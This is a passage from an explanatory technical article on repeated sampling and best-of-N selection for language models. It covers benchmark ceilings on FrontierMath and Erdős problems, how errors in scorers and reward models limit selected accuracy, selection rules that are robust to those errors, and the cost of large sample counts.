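Each time the number of runs doubles, the gain is about one percentage point smaller than the last, so the share of problems solved grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of runs. Epoch AI extended this pattern until the gains reached zero, and estimated that GPT-5 would never solve more than 50% of the problems. Together, 127 runs of many different models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Allowing for further gains from more runs, Epoch AI put the models' combined limit at 70%, but described this figure as guesswork.

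The estimate depends heavily on how the gains shrink. If ChatGPT Agent's gains fell by the same proportion with each doubling of the runs, instead of by the same number of points, further doublings would add about 20 more points rather than 6, and that system alone would approach 70%. Sixteen runs are too few to tell which pattern holds.

Epoch AI had allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems, but its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a revision that corrected 123 of the about 300 problems in this part of the benchmark and removed five more. A correct answer to a faulty problem can count as a failure however many samples one draws. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one such case, a public problem whose statement contained an error. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written.

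Of the 290 problems in the 2025 analysis, 125 had never been solved, which is close to the number that turned out to have errors. The two groups may not be the same, but any overlap would mean that part of the apparent ceiling came from errors in the benchmark. To find out how much, someone would have to regrade the old runs or repeat them on the corrected problems.

Scores rose for all models on the corrected version, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 87%. This shows how quickly an estimate like the one from 2025 goes out of date, though it doesn't contradict that estimate, which was about the models of that time.

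The change was even greater on Tier 4, a smaller set of harder problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs and eight across both, and all models to that point had together solved only nine. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected Tier 4. Better models must account for much of this increase, because the revision removed only seven problems and corrected 12 others.

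### Repeated attempts at open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids faulty answer keys by requiring formal proofs. The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. An AI agent must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and a proof checker decides whether it has succeeded. A Lean statement could still misstate its conjecture, but a proof that passes the checker does prove or disprove the statement as written.

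One attempt involves much more work than one sample in the earlier experiments. The agent can run programs, search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, and test and revise partial proofs. Each attempt is limited to 72 hours and $300. Much of the trial and error therefore happens within an attempt, where later steps can use earlier results.

With one attempt per conjecture, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, which raised the total to five:

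| Problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |

Problem 1, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture about how tightly such a set can be packed. Repeated solutions to the same problem sometimes differed. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six solutions to problem 74 contained three distinct arguments.

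The budgets and the agent's configuration varied between attempts, so these results don't form a proper pass@k curve. They still show that p can vary widely among problems that an expert selected for their difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them every time, while all 172 attempts at 56 others failed.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026, including at least 12 that GPT-6 Astra had not solved in these experiments. Many of the solutions came from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. We can't infer GPT-6 Astra's own p from another system's success on a problem, but that success shows that the problem was within reach of some AI system at the time.

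### What zero successes imply about p

If all n samples fail, the chance p that a single sample succeeds is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This approximation is too crude for small n. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Experiment | Failures on one problem | 95% upper limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on an Erdős problem | 3 | 63% |
| GPT-5 on a FrontierMath problem | 100 | 3% |
| Pythia on a CodeContests problem | 10,000 | 0.03% |

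Three failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. If GPT-6 Astra's true success rate on problem 548 is one in three, it would fail three times in a row 30% of the time. Some of the 56 problems without a success could easily have similar success rates.

The middle row comes from a test in which Epoch AI chose ten FrontierMath problems at random from those that no model had solved, and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times without success. Together, the 1,000 failures imply that the average p of the ten problems is below about 0.3%, a tighter limit than 3%.

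Even so, GPT-5 might solve some of these problems with more samples. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. Then p is 1/1,024, and 709 samples give an even chance of a solution. If all ten problems had been like this, the 1,000 extra runs would still have had a 38% chance of finding nothing. The test makes it unlikely that many of the unsolved problems were close to being solved, but it can't show that any of them has p = 0.

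Labels such as "out of reach" therefore depend on the number of samples. Zhou applies this label to a problem if the model would have at most a 40% chance of solving it in 256 samples, which corresponds to p of about 0.2% or less. At that threshold, the model would need only about 1,500 samples for a 95% chance of success. The label is useful for comparing models at a fixed number of samples, as Zhou does before and after reinforcement learning, but it does not establish what a model has learned.

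### How prompts, temperature and tools change p

The upper limits above apply only to the sampling settings tested. For CodeContests, Brown and colleagues used top-p truncation at 0.95 and stopped each program at 1,024 tokens, so a correct program that was longer, or that contained a token removed by truncation, could never be sampled. These settings can't fully explain Pythia's failure, since Gemma-2B solved some of the problems under the same conditions. But they mean that the failure can't be attributed to missing knowledge alone.

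Raising the temperature can increase p on some problems while lowering it on others. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) illustrates this with an invented benchmark that is half easy and half hard problems. At the lowest temperature, p is 0.60 on the easy problems and 0.25 on the hard ones. At the higher temperature that is best for ten samples, these become about 0.40 and 0.35. Average accuracy with one sample falls from 42.5% to 37.5%, but pass@10 rises from 97.2% to 99.0%, because nearly all the failures that remain after ten samples at the lowest temperature are on the hard problems.

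This explains how the best temperature for a benchmark can rise with k even though the best temperature for each problem stays the same. The benchmark's best temperature can also fall as k rises, as in an example Jeong constructs. The effect may be modest in practice, since Li and colleagues found that AlphaCode's results changed little over a wide range of temperatures. None of these experiments searched for the best prompt and temperature for each unsolved problem, so they don't show how many of those problems a different setup would solve.

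Access to information can matter more than extra samples. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other model had solved in any run, while GPT-5 solved only one such problem in 32 runs. Epoch AI attributes the difference to web search, because some of the problems require adapting obscure results from the literature. If so, the other models lacked information, and drawing more samples would have been a very inefficient way to find it. The comparison isn't controlled, though, since ChatGPT Agent differed from the other systems in more than web access.

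### Correct answers and sound reasoning

On GSM8K, MATH and FrontierMath, only the final answer is checked. A model can reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning or by guessing a common answer, and a large N gives it more chances to do so. This makes results such as Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH hard to interpret.

Brown and colleagues checked by hand 105 solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the expected answer on GSM8K, and judged the reasoning sound in 96. Even on problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 solutions. This is good evidence that most of the coverage on GSM8K came from sound reasoning, but they checked only one fairly capable model on easy problems. The result can't be assumed to hold for a much weaker model on MATH, where correct answers are far rarer.

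Three of the remaining nine solutions were for a problem with a wrong answer key. The problem asks how much a man loses on average when he bets on three horse races. The correct answer is $3.50, but the key gives $3. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never answered $3 in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only GSM8K problem in the study for which none of its answers were marked correct. The smaller model sometimes answered $3 and was marked correct.

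A proof checker removes this uncertainty because it checks every step, but it also makes the task harder. An OpenAI model solved Erdős's unit distance problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of that length came from a known theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. An agent that found the 18-page argument but ran out of budget while formalizing it would get the same score as one that did not know how to begin.

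## Experiments and theorems on scorers that make mistakes

Most tasks have no proof checker or answer key, so best-of-N has to rely on a scorer that is sometimes wrong. Drawing more samples raises coverage but also produces more wrong answers that the scorer rates highly. The accuracy of the selected answers can therefore level off or fall while coverage keeps rising.

### How scoring errors limit accuracy

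The simplest case is a scorer that accepts or rejects each answer, such as a set of unit tests. A program samples until the scorer accepts an answer, then returns it. The scorer's true-positive rate, T, is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate, F, is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

A sample is both correct and accepted with probability Tp, and both wrong and accepted with probability F(1 − p). The program stops at the first accepted answer, so the chance that it returns a correct one, known as the precision, is

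precision = Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p))

Suppose p is 0.1, T is 90% and F is 5%. Out of 1,000 samples, 100 are correct, and the scorer accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 45 of the 900 wrong answers. Two thirds of the accepted answers are therefore correct, and drawing more samples doesn't change that share. With a limit of 100 samples, coverage is above 99.99%, but selected accuracy is still 66.7%.

The same scorer does much worse on harder problems, where wrong answers greatly outnumber correct ones:

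| p | Precision | Average samples until acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.7% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 66.7% | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 17.1 |
| 0.001 | 1.8% | 19.7 |

If F is zero, as with a sound proof checker, precision is 100% and a low T only costs extra samples.

Accuracy can also fall as N grows if the scorer gives graded scores, as most reward models do. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are correct and score 0.8, 89.9% are wrong and score 0.3, and 0.1% are wrong but score 0.95. This scorer ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 99.9% of the time. But best-of-N succeeds only if the N answers include at least one correct answer and no wrong answer that scores 0.95, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.899^N.

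| N | Coverage | Selected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 64.5% |
| 44 | 99.0% | 94.8% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | over 99.99% | 0.7% |

This decline is called reward over-optimization. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* that the term applies only once selection is strong enough for the scorer's errors to outweigh the gains. In the example, that happens beyond 44 samples.

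### Early evidence of over-optimization

Cobbe and colleagues saw the decline on GSM8K beyond 400 samples with a 6-billion-parameter verifier. They suggested that a large enough search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly scores highly. They also found that a large model writing solutions for a small verifier did better than a small model writing for a large verifier. They took this as a sign that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues rather than checking the reasoning thoroughly.

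Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the decline more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgments at every N would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, selected answers by proxy score, and measured the gold score of the winners. As selection became stronger, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, they fitted the change in gold score with

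R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

The KL divergence was computed from N with the standard formula. The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β.

The N at which the peak occurs is very sensitive to β, because KL grows only with the logarithm of N. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at a KL of 4 nats, or about 148 samples. Halving β moves it to 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Real constants have to be fitted separately for each reward model. The experiment also can't measure how closely the gold model's preferences match those of people.

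### Unit tests that wrong programs can pass

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect of false positives on programming problems. They used HumanEval's original unit tests as the scorer and judged correctness with the much larger test suite of HumanEval+, an extended version of the benchmark. A false positive is a program that passes the original tests but fails the larger suite. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model, and 1,000 from one weak model that rarely passed. They also ran the experiment on MBPP+, an extended set of simple programming tasks, with 50 programs per problem.

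Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests, and across several model families this share fell almost linearly as single-sample accuracy rose. For some weak models, a program that had passed those tests was less likely to be correct than a single untested program from GPT-4o. If the tests are the only scorer, such a model can't match the accuracy of one GPT-4o attempt, however many programs it writes.

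Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that happen to pass. The precision formula gives a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. Even if wrong programs from every model passed equally often, a lower p alone would make a larger share of the passing programs wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that weak models' mistakes are especially hard to detect, though the ceiling on their accuracy is the same under either explanation.

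The researchers also read ten false positives by hand. One program, which was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, converted decimals to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. Some tasks don't specify what should happen in such cases, so a user might accept a few of these programs. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests, which suggests improving those tests would raise the ceiling considerably.

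#### When a wrong answer has a cost

A benchmark usually gives a wrong answer the same score as no answer, but in working software a subtle bug can be worse than having no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore scored each correct program 1 and each false positive −c, with zero if no program passed within K attempts. At c = 4, the best K was at most five for all four models they tested from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even though drawing more samples carried no penalty. When c was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

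Returning an accepted answer is worthwhile on average only if its precision exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. In the table above, the scorer's precision exceeds this threshold for problems with p = 0.5 but not for those with p = 0.1. Easy problems usually produce an accepted answer within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard problems, where they are more often wrong.

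Suppose half of a benchmark's problems have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0.01, with T and F unchanged. At c = 4, the average value per problem is 0.081 with one attempt, 0.083 with two, and 0.048 with three, and it is negative with four or more.

The best K depends heavily on c, and Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate c for any real application. With c = 0, extra attempts can only help, because a problem with no accepted program scores zero anyway. The best K also varied between models, and the researchers couldn't identify why. The share of false positives rose steeply with K for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, so the Code Llama models benefited from many more attempts when c was low.

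### What a coding agent loses in selection

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) gives single-sample accuracy, selected accuracy and coverage for the same system, which makes the loss easy to see. DeepSWE-Preview is a 32-billion-parameter agent that fixes software issues. On the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, it achieved:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, averaged over 16 runs | 42.2% |
| Selected from 8 attempts | 57.9% |
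| Selected from 16 attempts | 59.0% |
| Coverage with 16 attempts | 71.0% |

A perfect scorer would have gained 28.8 percentage points over a single attempt, and the actual selection gained 16.8. On 12% of the issues, the agent produced at least one fix that passed the benchmark's tests but submitted one that failed.

The system used two scorers to choose among attempted fixes. One language model, trained on correct and incorrect fixes, judged each attempt without running the code. Another wrote new tests, and the system preferred the fixes that passed the most. Either scorer alone added more than 10 points, and combining them worked better. Going from 8 to 16 attempts added only 1.1 points, so for this system a better scorer would probably help more than further attempts.

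### Why results at small N don't predict results at large N

A scorer with graded scores has a different T and F at each threshold. A very high threshold accepts almost nothing, so both rates are near zero. As the threshold falls, both rise toward 100%. Plotting T against F for all thresholds gives the scorer's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve goes straight up the left edge for a perfect scorer and is a diagonal line for one that guesses at random.

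Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that p and the ROC curve completely determine the accuracy of best-of-N on a problem with right and wrong answers. For N = 2, accuracy depends only on p and the area under the curve, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. As N grows, the winner increasingly comes from the very highest scores, and accuracy approaches

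sp / (sp + 1 − p)

Here s is the slope of the ROC curve at its bottom left corner, which measures how much more often correct answers reach the highest scores than wrong answers do. The formula is the precision formula with T/F replaced by its value at the strictest thresholds. For p = 0.1 and s = 18, the limit is two thirds, as in the first worked example. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer, the limit is 100%.

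A high area under the curve therefore doesn't guarantee good results at large N. In the earlier example with a few overrated answers, the area is 0.999, but every answer with the top score is wrong, so s is zero and accuracy falls to zero as N grows.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that results up to any fixed N are compatible with either perfect accuracy or complete failure at larger N. These results can rule out a later decline only if the ROC curve is concave, which means that a higher score never makes an answer less likely to be correct. Even then, early results give no useful upper limit on later accuracy.

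Their experiments with Qwen and Llama models show the same problem on a smaller scale. On one GSM8K question, accuracy was nearly identical across several scorers up to N = 3 and then diverged. On the whole GSM8K test set, judges with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well with few samples, but the larger one did better with more. The theory closely matched the measured accuracy on individual questions. However, the researchers used the same 1,000 answers per question to estimate the ROC curve and to simulate best-of-N, which makes the match weaker evidence for the theory.

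They also compared best-of-N with sampling until an answer scores above a fixed threshold. If the scorer's ROC curve is concave, the threshold method is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples, though the accuracy of both approaches the same limit as the number of samples grows. Best-of-N is easier to run in parallel, and its number of samples is known in advance.

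### How much error best-of-N can tolerate

The ROC results cover answers that are either right or wrong. Huang and colleagues analyze graded quality, comparing the answers that best-of-N returns with those of a better target model. Their coverage coefficient, C, measures how much more probable the target's answers are under the target than under the model being sampled:

C = the average of P_target(y) / P(y) over the target's answers

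If the target gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the sampled model gives them, C equals 1/p, so a problem with p = 0.01 has C = 100. Despite the name, C is not the coverage that pass@k measures.

They measure the reward model's error, ε, by taking the squared difference between its score and the true quality, averaging over the sampled model's answers, and taking the square root. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the target's average quality by at most about

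C/N + ε√N

The first term shrinks as N grows, because the batch is more likely to contain an answer as good as the target's. The second term grows because selection can make an overrated answer up to N times as likely as it is in a single sample. If quality runs from 0 to 1, C is 10 and ε is 0.01, each term is 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000, the second term is 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

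Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow this way in some cases. They also prove that in some cases best-of-N can't reach the best result possible with the same reward model, whatever N is used. In the worst case, any method must lose an amount roughly proportional to ε√C, about 0.03 in the example, while best-of-N can lose around 0.1 even with the best choice of N.

#### A more cautious selection rule

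Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, does reach this limit, up to a constant factor. It sets a cutoff score and returns an answer with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A separate parameter controls how far the rule can depart from the model's distribution, so increasing N doesn't automatically increase the risk. In reinforcement learning, "pessimism" means treating uncertain estimates as if they were too high.

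Huang and colleagues tested both methods with up to 8,192 samples per problem. These are the results on GSM8K for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, as percentage changes from its single-sample accuracy:

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
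| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The pessimistic rule prevents the loss with the weakest reward model and makes little difference with the two strongest. Replacing the weakest reward model with the strongest helps much more than changing the selection rule. The comparison somewhat favors the pessimistic rule, because the researchers tuned its parameter but kept N fixed for best-of-N. The small differences fit their theory, which predicts that well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

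#### A dispute over how to measure error

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that this analysis, from a paper Block co-authored, makes best-of-N look worse than it should. Rescaling the scores changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-N picks, so squared error seems a poor measure of how well a reward model will work. Developers also usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers, so there may be no true numerical score to measure the error against.

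Sriraman and Block instead measure the reward model's error, ε_pw, by how often it disagrees with the true preferences about two random answers from the sampled model. They measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the returned answer beats a single random sample. They also replace the coverage coefficient with E_M, the part of the target's probability that exceeds M times the sampled model's. E_M is zero if the target never makes an answer more than M times as probable as the sampled model does.

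Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-N falls short of the target's win rate by at most about

N × ε_pw + E_N

Apart from those omitted factors, no method can in general do better by this measure than best-of-N with a well-chosen N. The first term still grows with N, and the paper acknowledges that over-optimization remains a problem when N is too large.

The two sets of theorems don't contradict each other, because one is about average quality and the other is about win rate. A win counts the same whether the returned answer is slightly better or much better. Huang and colleagues' worst cases rely on rare answers of very high quality, which barely affect the win rate. Win rate seems reasonable for chat responses, where people can usually say which answer they prefer but not by how much. For a task such as making a program run faster, the size of the improvement matters,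 so average quality is the better measure. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a low pairwise error doesn't guarantee high average quality.

### Making selection less sensitive to errors

Sriraman and Block also propose a simple way to keep a large N from doing harm. A program draws N answers and returns one at random from the top N/M by score. Selection can then make any answer at most about M times as likely as it was under the model alone, however large N is.

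In the example with overrated answers, best-of-10,000 almost always fails. With N = 10,000 and M = 20, the program instead chooses among the top 500 answers. About 10 of these are overrated and 490 are correct, so it succeeds about 98% of the time. But M can be too large. With M = 1,000, the program chooses among only the top ten answers, which are usually all wrong.

Soft best-of-N, which Aminian and colleagues analyze, also selects at random but gives higher-scoring answers a better chance. It returns each answer with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). Setting β to zero gives an ordinary single sample, and a very large β gives best-of-N. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence can't exceed

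ln(N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−β)))

For a fixed β, this limit approaches β nats as N grows. At β = 3, for example, no answer can become more than about 20 times as probable as before.

Both methods limit selection in the same way for every answer, however reliable its score is. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead penalize the answers whose scores seem least reliable. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike the answers it was trained on, so the method lowers the answer's score in proportion to the squared prediction error. Training requires only prompts and sampled answers, not correctness labels.

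They tested this penalty with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model, using up to 512 samples per problem. They trained the network only on GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks test whether it works on unfamiliar problems. Each cell gives accuracy at the best N, followed by accuracy at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
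| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removes most of the decline. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy as rising steadily with N, but their figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. The gain over the reward model at its best N is 3.3 points, compared with 9.6 points at N = 512. Someone who could choose N well would therefore benefit less from the penalty.

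On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model giving high scores to answers that only look good, which they say happens when problems are much harder than those it was trained on. Answer format may also matter. In one GSM8K example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer set up the arithmetic incorrectly, but it also ignored the required format, and Yu and colleagues think the format probably made it look unusual.

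The low accuracy on MATH-500 is another reason for caution. In Bay and Yearick's experiment, a smaller model from the same family reached 27% on this benchmark with a single sample. Differences in prompting or grading may therefore explain many of the failures here. The GSM8K result is better evidence that the penalty helps, although the researchers trained the network on that kind of problem.

### Choosing a reward model in advance

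Testing every reward model on every task would be expensive, so developers often compare them on a benchmark first. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

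Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts best-of-N results. They used one 8-billion-parameter model to generate 16 answers per prompt on seven other evaluations, then used each of 113 reward models to choose among the answers. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average best-of-16 results, so differences in benchmark score account for about three quarters of the variation in results.

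The benchmark therefore seems useful for ruling out weak reward models. The correlation may be lower among the best ones, because the 113 models covered a wide range of quality. It was also lower for some individual tasks, including PopQA, a test of factual recall. All the results are for 16 samples, so they are weak evidence about performance at N = 1,000, where rare overrated answers have many more chances to be selected.

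## What large N costs

With a reliable checker, drawing more samples never lowers accuracy, so computation, memory and waiting time usually limit N. These don't all grow at the same rate.

### The cost formula

For a prompt of L_in tokens and N answers averaging L_out tokens, the cost is roughly

cost = L_in × a + N × (L_out × b + s)

Here a is the price of reading a token, b is the price of generating one, and s is the cost of scoring one answer. A server can process the prompt once and reuse the result for every sample, so the first term doesn't grow with N. But a user who sends N separate requests may pay for the prompt N times. When answers are long, the second term makes up most of the cost, so the total is nearly proportional to N.

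Computation can also be measured in arithmetic operations. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses the common approximation that generating a token takes two operations per model parameter. A reward model also needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so one as large as the generator can double the computation. Scoring still tends to be faster than generating, because the reward model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once.

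Memory can limit how many samples run in parallel. While a model writes an answer, the server stores intermediate results for every token so far. A model with 8 billion parameters might realistically need 131 kilobytes per token, or 2.1 gigabytes for an answer of 16,000 tokens. A hundred such answers need 210 gigabytes, so the server must use several processors or generate the answers in groups.

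If the server can't generate all N answers at once, the waiting time approaches the sum of their generation times, as Jacobson and colleagues explain. Even when it can, extra samples slow every step slightly, though this hardly matters if N is small compared with the number of answers the server is already generating.

### A priced example

The ARC Prize foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks made up of unfamiliar puzzles. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024, updated December 2025) gives a price of $80 per million tokens for OpenAI's o3-pro. At that price, a 16,000-token answer costs $1.28.

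The table shows the cost of reaching a 95% chance of success, using the earlier rule of about 3/p samples. It excludes the cost of the prompt and the scoring. The last column is for a program that draws one answer at a time and stops when a checker accepts one.

| p | Samples | Tokens | Cost of drawing them all | Average cost with stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 464,000 | $37 | $12 |
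| 0.01 | 299 | 4.8 million | $383 | $122 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 479 million | $38,344 | $12,160 |

Using a cheaper model lowers all of these costs in proportion to its price. Generating answers one at a time and stopping at the first success cuts the average cost to about a third, but it takes much longer. At two minutes per answer, 9,500 answers would take about 13 days.

### Why equal gains get more expensive

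Many benchmark scores rise by a roughly fixed number of points each time N doubles. Each doubling requires as many new samples as all the earlier ones together, so the price of the next few points equals everything spent so far. If the score rises by g points per doubling, raising it by Δ points multiplies the price by

2^(Δ/g)

If each doubling of N adds 2 points, gaining 10 points takes 32 times as many samples, and gaining 20 takes about 1,000 times as many. On FrontierMath, GPT-5's gains shrank with each doubling, so the number of samples needed for each further point grew even faster.

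### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 tasks from the first version of ARC-AGI, with two sample sizes. The costs below use the $80 price.

| Samples per task | Score | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $27 | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 | 13.8 |

Both rows average about 56,000 tokens per sample, so total token use grew in proportion to N, about 171-fold. Waiting time grew only about 11-fold, presumably because many samples ran in parallel.

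The larger run cost about $453,000 more in total and solved about 12 more tasks, which is roughly $38,000 for each additional task. The smaller run cost $35 per solved task. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

The gain is 1.6 points per doubling of N. If it continued at that rate, another 10 points would take about 80,000 samples and $355,000 per task. This is only an illustration, because two measurements can't show the shape of the curve.

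The dollar figures depend on an assumed price, because OpenAI had not yet set one for o3. Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quotes an early total of $6,677 for six samples on each of 400 public tasks, which implies about $60 per million tokens. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that ARC Prize later raised its estimate for the larger configuration from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per task. The estimate is now $4,560 for the same tokens, so token counts are a more stable measure than dollars.

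The result is also hard to attribute to best-of-N. ARC Prize doesn't explain how the system chose its answers from the samples, and only presumes that some evaluator model guided it. OpenAI had also trained the tested model on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and The Decoder reports that it scored 41% on this benchmark at the low setting and 53% at medium.

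AI systems have since moved on to harder versions of ARC-AGI. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 test in results released on December 4, 2026. The best reached 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and all the winning systems can run offline. ARC-AGI-3 puts agents in interactive environments without telling them the rules or the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with a special test setup.

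### What model announcements leave out

Together AI's announcement of DeepSWE-Preview is more informative than the o3 results because it gives N, the selection method, single-attempt accuracy and coverage. Readers can work out from these that going from 8 to 16 attempts roughly doubled the compute used for generation for a small gain.

The o3 results include no sample size between 6 and 1,024. They also include no single-sample score, so we can't tell how much of the performance came from sampling, and no coverage, so we can't tell whether a better scorer would have helped. A price based only on generated tokens can leave out the cost of scoring, which matters if the scorer is itself a large model.

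### Choosing a method by difficulty

Snell and colleagues tested whether treating easy and hard questions differently could match best-of-N with fewer samples. They used PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 questions from MATH, which they sorted into five difficulty levels by the model's single-sample success rate. They chose mathematics because they expected test-time compute to help most when a model already has the basic knowledge a question requires.

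One set of experiments compared best-of-N with beam search, in which the model proposes several first steps, a reward model scores them, and the program continues only from the best ones, repeating this until the solutions are complete. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with few samples but often did worse with many. On easy questions, its accuracy dropped as the number of samples grew, apparently because it found solutions that the reward model wrongly scored highly, such as ones padded with repetitive steps. On the third and fourth difficulty levels, it did consistently better than best-of-N.

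In the other set, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the model to revise, training it to produce a correct answer after seeing up to four wrong ones so that later attempts could build on earlier ones. A single chain of revisions worked best on easy questions, while several chains in parallel often worked best on hard ones. Revision also turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, so the program still needed a scorer or a vote to choose an answer from the whole chain.

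In the search experiments, picking the best option for each difficulty level took 16 samples to nearly match best-of-64. With revisions, it took 64 samples to beat best-of-256. The reported fourfold saving comes from these results.

The saving doesn't count the 2,048 samples per question used to measure difficulty, which is eight times as many as best-of-256 uses. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training a model to predict difficulty directly. Their result therefore shows what a program could save if estimating difficulty took almost no compute.

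Later work suggests that the best test-time strategy doesn't transfer easily between systems. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) finds that it depends heavily on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared strategies on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that none was best in every case.

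Beam search and revisions alter the probability of reaching a given answer, so they can change what a program finds as well as what it costs to run. However, no search method made meaningful progress on the hardest fifth of the questions.

#### When a larger model is a better use of compute

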